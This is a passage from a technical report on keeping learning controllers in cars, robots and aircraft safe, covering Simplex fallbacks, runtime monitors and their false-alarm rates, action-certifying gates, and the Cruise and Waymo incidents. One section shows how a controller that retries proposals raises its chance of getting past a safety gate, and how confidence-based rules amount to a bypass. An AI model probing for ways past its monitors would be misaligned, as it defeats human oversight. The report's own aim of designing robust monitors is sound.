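The team tested the method on a simulated car changing lanes at 16 m/s. The target sideways position was 1 metre for the first four seconds and 3 metres after that, and the car had to stay within 1 metre of the target. The original cost function weighted each of four errors (sideways position, heading, slip angle and rate of turn) by 10 and steering effort by 2.

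With these weights, the car changed lanes successfully. The researchers then altered the equations of motion from the fourth second onwards, and the car wavered and left its lane under the same weights. The search produced new weights of 96.11, 1.2, 1 and 1.5 for the four errors and 1 for steering effort. Relative to steering effort, the weight on sideways position was now about 19 times as large as before. With the new weights, the car completed the lane change under the altered equations.

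Mustafa and colleagues report that it did so without violating any constraint. This cannot be literally true, because a target that jumps 2 metres immediately leaves the car more than 1 metre away. They can only mean that the car obeyed the rule apart from the jump.

The simulation is also a weak test of the slippery-road example. The altered terms represent a change in speed rather than a loss of grip, and the solution was to hold the line more firmly, whereas the example called for lowering a target. In the model, sideways force keeps growing in proportion to the tyres' slip angle, but real tyres on ice soon reach a limit beyond which steering harder adds no force. The team had also learned the fitness function offline. Finally, one scenario can't show how often the search would fail.

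### What the method guarantees

Two theorems support the design. The first is that the fitness is finite only if there are starting states from which some policy obeys every rule. The second is that, given enough suitable data, the lower layer's calculation converges on the best policy for any admissible setting.

The first theorem has a gap. Its proof needs a formula that is negative exactly when a rule is violated. To make the mathematics easier, the paper replaces the lowest margin with a smooth formula, which as printed adds all the margins together. A violation of −0.5 on one rule and a margin of 2 on another then give 1.5, which looks safe. The usual smooth formula, −log Σe^(−margin), is always negative when a rule is violated, but it can also be negative when none is. For example, two margins of 0.5 give −0.19.

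Even with a sound proof, the guarantee would assume that in every circumstance at least one admissible setting is safe. Designers set the admissible range in advance from what they already know. If the lowest admissible target speed is 5 m/s and the road is sheet ice on a slope, every setting may be unsafe. The search would then fail, and the design provides no other action.

Neither theorem limits how long the correction takes. At 16 m/s, a heading error of 2 degrees carries the car sideways at 0.56 m/s, which uses up a 1-metre margin in 1.8 seconds. In that time, the upper layer would have to detect the change, record new data, find a setting and compute a policy, all while the old policy continued to steer. Even a safe setting helps only if the new policy can still recover from the car's current state. Because of these two problems, the system needs a Simplex fallback beneath the two layers.

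### Slowing down unstable learning

A controller that keeps learning can also get worse because the learning itself goes wrong. In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, Zhang, Su and Li (2026) regulate the pace of learning without changing the objective.

The controller keeps a number between 0 and 1, called trust, that depends on how much the learner's prediction errors vary. During training, the learner predicts how much reward it will collect, then compares this with the reward it receives and its next prediction. If these errors vary less than they have on average recently, trust rises by a small step. Otherwise, it falls by a larger one, so it takes several good updates to make up for a bad one. Trust determines the learning rate, which sets how far each update can change the policy. When trust is below a threshold, the controller may reduce the learning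 rate but not raise it above normal.

To test this, the team saved 23 versions of a policy during ordinary training in simulation. Starting from each version, they corrupted the learning signal by randomly reversing its sign, which pushed some updates in the wrong direction. They then removed the corruption and compared recovery with and without the controller. The learner finished with a higher reward with the controller in 13 cases and without it in 10. If the controller had no effect, a split at least this favourable would still occur by chance about a third of the time. On efficiency of recovery, the split was 12 to 11.

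The benefit was clearest when the corruption had reduced the policy's reward by 30 to 50 per cent. The regulated learner recovered more efficiently in six of these eight cases, but in only four of the eleven milder ones. These groups are too small to establish a pattern, and the results do not support the paper's claim of a significant reduction in training failures.

The experiment also replaced the design's warning signal with a sharp drop in reward between updates, which triggered a 15 per cent cut in the learning rate. The original signal was meant to work even when the reward was unreliable, which a signal based on reward cannot do.

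Lowering the learning rate limits further damage but does not undo earlier damage. One of the 23 policies collapsed so far that it did not recover during the experiment. Restoring a saved version of the policy would reverse the damage, but the controller cannot do this. The controller also cannot guarantee safety, because a policy can be dangerous even when its learning is stable.

### Scoring the health of learning in aircraft

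A project at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University applies a similar idea to air taxis and drones. Hever Moncayo leads the four-year project, which has $6.7 million in NASA funding and includes Georgia Tech as a partner (Georgia Tech, 2025). Embry-Riddle justifies the project as DARPA justified Assured Autonomy, by saying that existing assurance methods assume a deployed system does not learn.

*Assured Learning for Intelligent Dynamic Systems*, by Jado Puente, Budihartono and Cabrera Gaspar, describes the project's proposed cognitive index, which measures how closely a component's current learning matches a desired healthy pattern. Because a learning component produces too many signals to supervise one by one, the method first compresses them into a few. If the index indicates poor learning, the upper layer adjusts the component's internal parameters or its learning strategy. The components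 this layer supervises include guidance, flight control and the software that tracks the aircraft's own faults.

The evidence is still very preliminary. The team presented the method at a conference in January 2026, with a reduced case study in which they calculated the index for one controller in normal and abnormal conditions. A useful monitor would also need measured rates of false and missed alarms, and evidence that its adjustments restore good performance before the aircraft is in danger. The index also depends on which pattern the engineers choose as healthy, and an aircraft adapting correctly to a damaged wing might learn in a way that looks unhealthy by the standards of normal flight.

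### Learning behind a fallback

Lui Sha, one of the originators of Simplex, has worked with colleagues on robots that keep learning while they operate, with a fallback to protect them. In these systems, the fallback both replaces and corrects the learner, because the learner also trains on what the fallback did when it took over.

In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) took a neural network that had learned to walk in simulation and let it keep learning on a real four-legged robot. Whenever the fallback intervened, the system stored the fallback's action in the learner's memory in place of the unsafe one, as an example of how to recover.

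*Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner practise only within a fixed fraction of the limits, so that the fallback has time to act. If the limit on heading error is 0.2 radians and the fraction is 0.6, the fallback takes over at 0.12. The fallback then has to bring the robot back into the practice region as well as keep it safe, because otherwise the learner gets no further practice.

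These fallbacks rely on a model of the robot's physics, which may be accurate on firm ground but wrong on ice. The 2025 system therefore updates the model from the latest sensor readings each time the fallback takes over. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) prove that such a fallback is safe if the remaining error in the model stays below a known bound. They acknowledge that this condition may not hold in places such as disaster zones, so they add a mechanism that estimates the error and tries to compensate for it.

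Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026) ran the most demanding test so far in a forest. Their system, CogRun, described in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, ran entirely on a computer carried by a four-legged robot. The learner turned camera and motion data into movement commands 20 times a second, and a non-learning fallback computed its own 200 times a second. The fallback took over if the robot came within 1.2 metres of an obstacle or if its body height differed from 0.3 metres by more than 0.15 metres.

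CogRun also corrects the learner before a takeover. It finds similar past situations in which the fallback was in control, averages the fallback's actions, and blends this average with the learner's command. The learner's command has almost all the weight near the centre of the safe region, and the weight shifts to the fallback's past actions towards the edge.

The robot made 20 consecutive trips along a path of packed dirt and loose stones, learning as it went. It completed 19 without falling or hitting anything, and on the other it entered an area it could not cross safely. The researchers also tested three earlier systems that protect a learner with a fallback, on 20 trips each, and these fell or collided 9, 9 and 10 times.

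Real-DRL was one of the systems that failed nine times, although two of the same researchers had proved a safety guarantee for it the year before. The proof may still be correct, since it applies only while the error in the physics model stays within its bound, which nobody can check in advance in a forest. CogRun completed 20 trips without a fall or collision, but if the trips were independent, that record would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

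### Correction compared with replacement

Replacing the learner is much faster than correcting it. In Cao and colleagues' system, computing a new fallback policy usually took between 10 and 40 milliseconds. The learner needed five minutes of walking, in 20 runs of 15 seconds each, before it could stay safe with the fallback switched off, which is too long for a robot that is about to fall. Blending commands, as CogRun does, can help immediately, but only if the fallback has already handled a similar situation.

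Correcting the learner performs better than replacing it, because a fallback remains as cautious as its designers made it. Mao and colleagues compared their full system with its fallback alone on a simulated course of uneven and icy ground. Both finished safely, but the full system took 45.3 seconds and used 21.7 kilojoules, while the fallback took 55.5 seconds and used 26.8 kilojoules. The learner had already trained for 4,500 runs, so a machine that encounters new conditions only briefly may never gain enough to justify the training.

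Replacement is also easier to prove safe, because a Simplex proof stays valid however the learner changes. Correction produces a new policy each time, so any proof about the old policy no longer applies. The new policy's safety depends on a search or training process succeeding in untested conditions.

Engineers can still use correction above a fallback without weakening the proof, provided the upper layer can change only the learner and not the fallback, the switching rule or the safety limits. Mustafa and colleagues' simulation shows that this separation is easy to lose. Its rule requires the car to stay within 1 metre of a set-point that the upper layer may change, so a search could satisfy the rule by moving the set-point towards a car that is leaving its lane.

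## What happens when the monitor is wrong?

When a component rarely fails, even an accurate monitor's alarms are mostly false. Suppose a car's perception network makes an error on 1 frame in 1,000. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of the errors and gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of the correct frames. In 100,000 frames, the network makes 100 errors and the monitor catches 95. The monitor also gives 1,998 false alarms on the 99,900 correct frames, so only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or 4.5 per cent, are real.

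At 10 frames a second, this car's monitor raises a false alarm about every 5 seconds, while a real error occurs every 100 seconds. The car would be unusable if every alarm triggered emergency braking. The monitor also misses an error about every 33 minutes. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent without the monitor detecting fewer errors.

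Existing monitors can be much worse than this invented one. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a network that finds road users in lidar scans. The network missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car in 918 of 6,019 test frames (15 per cent). With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of these frames, their best monitor gave false alarms on 76 per cent of the others. About 18 per cent of its alarms were real, barely more than the 15 per cent expected from flagging frames at random. With the threshold set to catch only half of the frames with misses, it gave false alarms on 24 per cent of the others, and about 27 per cent of its alarms were real.

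How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on how much harm each one does. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated this limit for simulated robot arms that stop, reset and start again after an alarm. In one set of 481 runs, 66 failed, so there were about six successes for every failure. Intervening therefore saved time overall only if stopping one failure early saved more time than needless resets wasted across six successful runs. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would lose more time than it saved if it interrupted more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. None of the real monitors proved better than never intervening.

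These robots lost only time when they failed. Where a failure could kill someone, many more false alarms are worth accepting, especially if the first response is mild, such as releasing the accelerator.

### Waiting for several alarms

One way to reduce needless braking is to brake only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms on successive frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million. The invented car would then brake needlessly about once every three and a half hours.

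However, successive frames are nearly identical, so whatever causes one false alarm often causes the next. Suppose 80 per cent of false alarms are followed by another in the next frame. The same 2 per cent of frames then occur in bursts that begin about every 25 seconds. Since 64 per cent of these bursts last at least three frames, the car would still brake needlessly about every 39 seconds.

The rule also makes the monitor slower and less sensitive. It misses any error that lasts one or two frames, although such short errors may do no harm. If detections are independent, it catches 0.95³, or 86 per cent, of errors that last exactly three frames. For longer errors, the third alarm comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres in that time. Engineers have to add this distance to the margin the fallback needs.

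*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) measures this margin in monitoring cycles, sorting a vehicle's states by how many wrong readings in a row it can tolerate. From a "safer" state, the vehicle can misjudge the danger for two cycles without breaking its safe-distance rule. From a "safe" state it can do so for one cycle, and from an "unsafe" state it must judge correctly every time. Waiting for a third alarm takes two cycles, so a vehicle can wait only if it starts from a "safer" state.

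A monitor can also learn from a sequence of frames instead of counting alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues gave theirs four frames, half a second apart. At the threshold that caught 95 per cent of bad frames, this reduced the share of good frames wrongly flagged from 82 to 76 per cent.

Delayed braking played a part in a fatal crash on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car with Uber's developmental driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software determined only a second before impact that it could not avoid her. Braking at that point could only have softened the impact, but Uber's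 engineers had added a feature called action suppression, which held back planned braking for a full second so that the car would not react violently to false alarms. The crash owed more to an earlier fault, in which the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and treated her as a new object each time, so it could not predict her path.

### Repeated tests

A small chance of error on each test can become a large chance of at least one error over many tests. If a monitor raises false alarms on 2 per cent of frames, independently from frame to frame, the chance of at least one false alarm in 5 seconds (50 frames) is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent.

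Two monitors limit the chance of any false alarm over a whole run. Both check whether a mathematical certificate of safety, such as a barrier function, still holds while the machine operates. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) keeps the probability of an alarm during a run below a chosen level if the certificate is valid. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) gives a similar guarantee across all the times at which it samples the system. These guarantees cover only false alarms, and the researchers rely on experiments to show how well the monitors detect an invalid certificate.

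Repetition is more dangerous when the error is to approve an unsafe action. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (September 2026) analysed a gate that checks each action a learned controller proposes. They call an action viable if it obeys the safety rules and leaves the fallback able to keep the system safe. If the gate wrongly admits 5 per cent of non-viable actions, a single non-viable proposal has a 5 per cent chance of being approved. Many planners try again after a rejection, or generate several plans and use one that passes, which can increase that chance.

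If ten proposals are all non-viable and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

With 50 proposals, it is 92 per cent. Trying different actions is enough, even if the controller is not malicious and has no information about the gate.

The 40 per cent figure depends on how the tests' errors are related. If the tests all fail together because they rely on the same faulty measurement, the risk stays at 5 per cent however many actions the controller proposes. If no two tests ever fail together, the risks add up, to 50 per cent for ten proposals and 100 per cent for twenty. The risk for a real gate that judges every proposal from the same sensor data is probably between these extremes. The figures apply only when every proposal is non-viable, so they are not the overall probability of an accident.

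### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to certify a set of actions before any proposal is evaluated. The gate first computes every state the machine might be in, given its measurements, and then finds the actions that are viable in all of those states. It admits a proposal only if it belongs to this set. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

In the earlier car example, the safety filter limits acceleration to 6(h/v − 1), where v is the car's speed and h is the distance left over after full braking. At 20 m/s, with an obstacle 50 metres away, the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more. If the sensor can only place the obstacle between 47 and 53 metres away, the filter has to assume 47 metres, which requires braking at 1.9 m/s² or more. However many accelerations the learned controller proposes, the filter will reject any above −1.9 m/s².

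Retrying no longer increases the risk, because the controller can only choose from a fixed set. A controller can execute a non-viable proposal only if the set contains one, and in that case some controller could choose it. The worst-case probability of executing a non-viable proposal is therefore exactly the probability that the set contains one. Barrier-function filters already work this way when given the machine's state and a correct model of the machine.

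For a complete run, the team proves that

probability of a safety violation ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the gate's range of possible states. In the example, this would happen if the obstacle were 45 metres away. εₜ is the probability that, at step t, the gate's calculation admits an action that is not viable throughout that range, and Σ sums this over all steps. The last term, η, is the remaining probability that the design-time safety argument is wrong, for instance because the fallback does not perform as its proof assumes. The bound is a sum because a violation requires at least one of these failures.

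The middle term can easily dominate. Suppose Γ is 0.001 and η is 0.0001 for a one-hour drive. If the gate checks actions by a random method that errs once in a million decisions, the drive's 36,000 decisions add 0.036, and the total is about 3.7 per cent. If the gate uses a fixed calculation that is always correct for the given range of states, this term is zero and the total falls to 0.11 per cent. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the machine's state.

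That estimate must hold for all the measured quantities together and for the whole run. If engineers give each of 13 independent quantities a 95 per cent interval, all 13 intervals are right at once only 51 per cent of the time. The estimate must also stay valid when the controller changes. Conformal methods calibrated on one controller's runs do not guarantee this, because a new controller may take the machine into different situations.

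If these conditions hold and the learned controller can reach the motors and brakes only through the gate, the bound remains valid however the controller changes, as a Simplex proof does. The result is purely theoretical. It assumes that engineers have a verified fallback and know which actions are viable in each state, though for most machines they can only approximate the set of viable actions.

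### When two situations look alike

A gate cannot both block unsafe actions and permit useful ones if its sensors cannot distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any gate with such sensors can achieve.

Take two situations, A and B, and an action that is viable in A but not in B. The false-admission risk, α, is an upper limit on the probability that the gate admits a non-viable action in B. Lost usefulness, β, is the probability that the gate refuses the action in A, where it would be safe. Distinguishability, δ, is the largest difference between A and B in the probability of any reading or group of readings. It is 0 if both situations produce the same evidence equally often, and 1 if the evidence always separates them. The proof takes four steps:

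1. In A, the gate admits the action with probability 1 − β.
2. In B, admitting the action is an error, so the gate does so with probability α at most.
3. The gate decides only from the evidence, so its probability of admitting the action can differ between A and B by at most δ.
4. Therefore 1 − β is at most α + δ, which means that α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Suppose a car approaches a bend with a dark patch on the road that could be water or ice. It can safely keep its speed on water but not on ice. Its camera detects a glint on 60 per cent of icy patches and 30 per cent of wet ones, so δ is 0.3. If the gate lets the car keep its speed whenever there is no glint, it wrongly allows this on 40 per cent of icy patches and needlessly refuses it on 30 per cent of wet ones. These two error rates add up to 0.7, or 1 − δ, which is the lowest total any gate could achieve with this camera.

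If the engineers accept a false-admission risk of only 1 per cent, the theorem implies that the car must slow down for at least 69 per cent of wet patches. With this camera, the car would slow down for 98 per cent of them, because the gate could let it keep its speed on only one in 40 of the patches without a glint.

More measurements help only if each one carries some information about the difference between the two situations, so they do not help if the sensor responds identically to water and ice. In a standard model with random sensor noise, δ grows at most with the square root of the number of measurements. If the two situations differ by a tenth of the noise level in each measurement, 100 measurements can raise δ to at most 0.5.

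Wan and colleagues describe three ways to handle this ambiguity. Engineers can rule it out at design time, for example by restricting the car to places where ice cannot form. The car can act only in ways that are safe under both interpretations, such as slowing to a speed that is safe on ice. If the learned controller has no such action, the fallback takes control and might stop the car before it reaches the patch.

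These options are exhaustive only if the gate must be safe in every situation it cannot rule out. Engineers who work to a risk budget can also accept some false admissions when the dangerous situation is rare. If one dark patch in 1,000 is ice, a gate that wrongly admits 40 per cent of icy patches makes that error on 0.04 per cent of dark patches. This calculation depends on the engineers' estimate of how often ice occurs, which may be far too low on a cold morning.

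### What a component's own confidence can do

A learned component's confidence in its own output can make a safety check stricter, but it must never replace the check. Suppose the gate certifies a set of actions and then removes some because the network's reported confidence is low. The remaining actions are still certified, so the guarantee holds. But if the gate skips certification whenever reported confidence is high, nothing prevents a network that is confident and wrong from taking an unsafe action. Wan and colleagues treat such a rule as a bypass, under which no limit on risk holds.

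In the lidar experiment, Yatbaz and colleagues tried to predict missed road users from the network's highest detection score, assuming that a low score indicated trouble. This method ranked a bad frame as more suspicious than a good one only 43.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The team suggests this happened because, in a crowded scene, at least one object is likely to get a high score even when another is missed.

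A system that skipped its checks on high-confidence frames would therefore have skipped them where errors were slightly more common. This measure of confidence was crude, and a better one might have predicted errors better than chance. But when a network misses an object completely, there may be no detection to give a low score. The guarantee also has to cover the cases where a confidence measure is wrong, even if the measure is accurate on average.

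The same rule applies to competence monitors, which may start the fallback early but must not overrule a danger check. A low competence estimate can also reduce the speed limit or widen a safety margin, but false alarms then make the machine slower and more cautious.

### Failures that the monitor and controller share

A monitor adds little if it fails on the same inputs as the component it monitors. Shakarian describes error predictors trained on the same data as the main network, so they can fail on the same inputs. Running several copies of a network has a similar weakness, since a flaw in the design or training affects every copy. Bansal and colleagues note that using different algorithms or sensors reduces these shared failures.

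A monitor that reads the network's internal signals depends on the network even more directly. In the landing experiment by Dario and colleagues, such a monitor caught about 20 per cent of errors on ordinary images but only 6 per cent under the heaviest random noise.

The detection rate depends on the type of disturbance. Under extreme brightness, the same monitor caught 34 per cent of errors, a better rate than on ordinary images. A single detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how a monitor will perform in conditions that differ from the test.

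Separate sensors can remove one common cause of failure, but they also add complications. The Volvo in the Tempe crash had its own automatic braking system, but IEEE Spectrum reports that it was switched off because its radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

### When a better controller weakens its monitor

Even a separate monitor can become less effective when engineers improve the controller. Suppose a network makes 100 errors in 100,000 frames. The monitor catches 99 per cent of the 90 errors that are easy to detect and 59 per cent of the ten that are hard. Overall, it catches 95 per cent and misses about five.

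Retraining then removes all the easy errors and leaves the hard ones. The network now makes ten errors instead of 100, but the monitor catches only 59 per cent of them and misses about four. An engineer who still assumed 95 per cent would expect it to miss only one error in every 200,000 frames. If retraining also raised the number of hard errors from ten to 15, the monitor would miss six, and the monitored car would be less safe than before even though the network made far fewer errors.

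Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They saved five versions of a neural network as it learned to drive. The monitor, which did not learn, used lidar to track obstacles and braked if the car came too close, while the network relied on other sensors. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed each run and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash.

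The table gives the results with twice the normal number of vehicles on the road.

| Version of the network | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, version 5 crashed 26 per cent less often than version 2, but with the monitor it crashed 18 per cent more often, because the monitor prevented a smaller share of version 5's crashes. In normal traffic, the crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.50 per kilometre with version 2 to 0.29 with version 5, while the share of crashes the monitor prevented fell from 76 to 57 per cent. As a result, the crash rate with the monitor rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125 per kilometre.

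With version 5, the monitored car crashed an average of 0.174 times per kilometre across the four traffic levels. A prediction that assumed the monitor was as effective as it had been with version 2 would have been 0.107, which is 39 per cent too low. The monitor still made every version safer, and monitored version 5 was safer than monitored version 1.

The experiment shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is. All five versions came from one training process, and even the best crashed far more often than any usable car. The test also understated the harm a monitor can do, because the researchers did not let the car brake in response to false alarms. The monitor gave false alarms on 0.4 to 1 per cent of frames, or one every 10 to 25 seconds on average, and in real traffic sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision.

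No later study appears to have replicated this with a more mature controller. The closest is the landing experiment by Dario and colleagues, which varied the images but not the network. It confirms that a monitor's detection rate depends on the mix of errors it faces, but doesn't show how retraining changes that mix.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. Engineers cannot instead multiply the new controller's failure rate by the old monitor's miss rate, a shortcut related to the two-channel reliability argument.

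This is consistent with the bound from Wan and colleagues, which holds for any controller because their gate checks every action against every state it cannot rule out. The lidar monitor had only a measured success rate, averaged over the crashes that one version of the network happened to cause. The detection rates of most competence monitors are averages of this kind, so engineers need to measure them again whenever they retrain the network.

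## What makes a fallback safe?

Engineers verify a fallback under assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, and the proof says nothing about what happens when those assumptions fail. In the earlier braking example, the fallback slows the car at 6 m/s², so the decision module switches to it when a stationary obstacle is about 42.5 m away. Suppose a wet road halves the available braking to 3 m/s². Before the next check, the car can still travel 6.1 m and reach 20.9 m/s, but it then needs

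20.9² / (2 × 3) = 72.8 m

to stop. The switching distance rises to about 79 m.

A decision module that still assumes a dry road will switch at 42.5 m, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s even though the switch and the brakes both work as designed. Designers can assume the worst grip the car might meet, but the fallback will intervene too early on dry roads. They can have the car estimate its grip, but the estimate may be wrong. They can also lower the speed limit in rain. With 3 m/s² of braking, the car would have to slow to about 14 m/s to keep the switching distance at 42.5 m.

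The braking calculation also assumes that a stationary car is safe. Whether it is safe depends on where it stops, what is around it and how many other cars stop at the same time.

### The minimal risk condition

An automated car's fallback should bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. In January 2020, the British Standards Institution (BSI) defined this as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". By June, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* defined it more modestly as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. Reasons for ending a trip include a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the automated system, departure from the operational design domain and a driver's failure to respond to a takeover request.

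The engineering society SAE defines "minimal risk condition" similarly in J3016, which sets out the levels of driving automation. At levels 4 and 5, the automated system has to reach this condition without relying on a human driver (Stanford CIS, 2022). Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading because the car only has to be stopped and stable, even though some other action might have carried less risk.

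### Choosing a fallback

ISO (2024), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, divides a car's stopping manoeuvres into types, including a straight stop, a stop within the lane and a stop on the shoulder. It does not cover how a car detects that it needs to stop. Reaching a safer stopping place usually requires more capability from the vehicle. The robotaxi company Cruise ranked its fallbacks by how much of the system still worked. A car with a moderate fault would pull over at the roadside. One that had partly lost its main driving system would slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, and one that had lost it completely would stop quickly in its lane.

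Other machines have different options, and each depends on something that may fail.

| Fallback | What it depends on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, grip and following traffic that can react | A rear-end collision or a blocked road |
| Pull over | Steering, a correct map and a clear path | Driving into or over something undetected |
| Loiter in the air | Engine power, fuel and clear airspace | Running short of fuel |
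| Land | Navigation, flight controls and a reachable runway | An unsuitable runway or a failed approach |
| Simpler autopilot | Accurate measurements and a recoverable starting state | Steering by the same wrong data as the learned controller |
| Human | Attention, time and an understanding of the situation | A late or mistaken response |

Loitering only postpones the need for another fallback. An aircraft 25 minutes from a runway with 40 minutes of fuel can circle for at most 15 minutes, or less if it needs a reserve. A simpler autopilot can keep a machine on its route, as the path-following fallbacks did on Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, but the machine also needs a safe way to end the journey.

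### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) includes an analysis of the causes by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

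The taxi's collision software could make it pull over or stay where it was. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the response depended on who or what was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly recorded a side impact and made the taxi pull over.

Exponent traced this to an error about the pedestrian's position. The software had repeatedly failed to classify her as a pedestrian, but that did not affect its response, because it treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible person. The map also contributed by mislabelling the edge of the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane and could have stopped there, but it moved on.

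Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the ordinary sense. The brakes, steering and pull-over manoeuvre worked, but the manoeuvre was wrong for the situation. A proof that the taxi could follow a path to the kerb would not have covered the case where a person was underneath the taxi. Even switching to a fallback early is safe only if the fallback suits the scene. When a system has several fallbacks, the logic that chooses between them needs assurance too.

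A cruder check eventually stopped the taxi. The pedestrian's body made one rear wheel turn at a different rate from the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the taxi recorded a malfunction and began to stop. It came to rest three seconds later. Koopman notes that without this check, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check used wheel speeds, so it did not depend on the mistaken estimate of her position.

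Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help, and should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise's taxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise's engineers to make the cars move quickly.

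Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the taxi still. It estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles before the crash. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is roughly 5 to 40 per cent, so driving that far without one would have been weak evidence that the fallback was safe. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had by then ceased operations.

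### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis operated by Alphabet's Waymo blocked traffic when they stopped during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The outage darkened traffic lights across the city and at one point affected 130,000 customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

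Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during that Saturday's power cut. The power cut also caused a surge of confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some replies and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

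Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. Normally they receive ten requests a minute, and cars rarely wait. If a power cut raises this to 50, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits about seven and a half minutes for an operator.

To rely on a remote operator as a fallback, engineers have to show that replies will arrive in time when a whole fleet needs them at once. A test of one car at one dark traffic signal would not show this, because an operator would be free to help. The same limitation applies to robots that learn from feedback when to ask a person for help, if they learn while help is readily available.

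The stopped cars can also obstruct one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who has seen this happen, points out that clearing the jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also considers a worse case in which the power cut disables wireless networks and no car can receive help. He wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. He argues that if a car waiting for help pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it may belong at level 3 rather than level 4.

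Waymo paused its service during the power cut, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce requests for help in the next power cut, but other emergencies could still make many cars ask for help at the same time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman calls on regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake.

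A rule that always favoured stopping would have helped in Cruise's case but made Waymo's worse. Cruise's taxi needed a more accurate picture of the scene before it moved, and staying still would have prevented the dragging. Waymo's cars needed to keep moving or clear the road, and the company needed enough capacity to support them all.

### Handing control to a person

A human inside the vehicle doesn't have to wait in a queue for remote help but does need time to react. According to Exponent's review of earlier research, most people who are already driving respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead. The review also reports that attentive drivers who expect a hazard take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, and that drivers take about 2 to 3 seconds when an unexpected hazard appears at night.

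At 20 m/s, a driver who takes 3 seconds to respond travels 60 m before braking and another 33.3 m while stopping on a dry road. So the car must be at least 93 m from the obstacle when the hazard appears, more than twice the automatic fallback's switching distance. On the wet road, it must be 127 m away.

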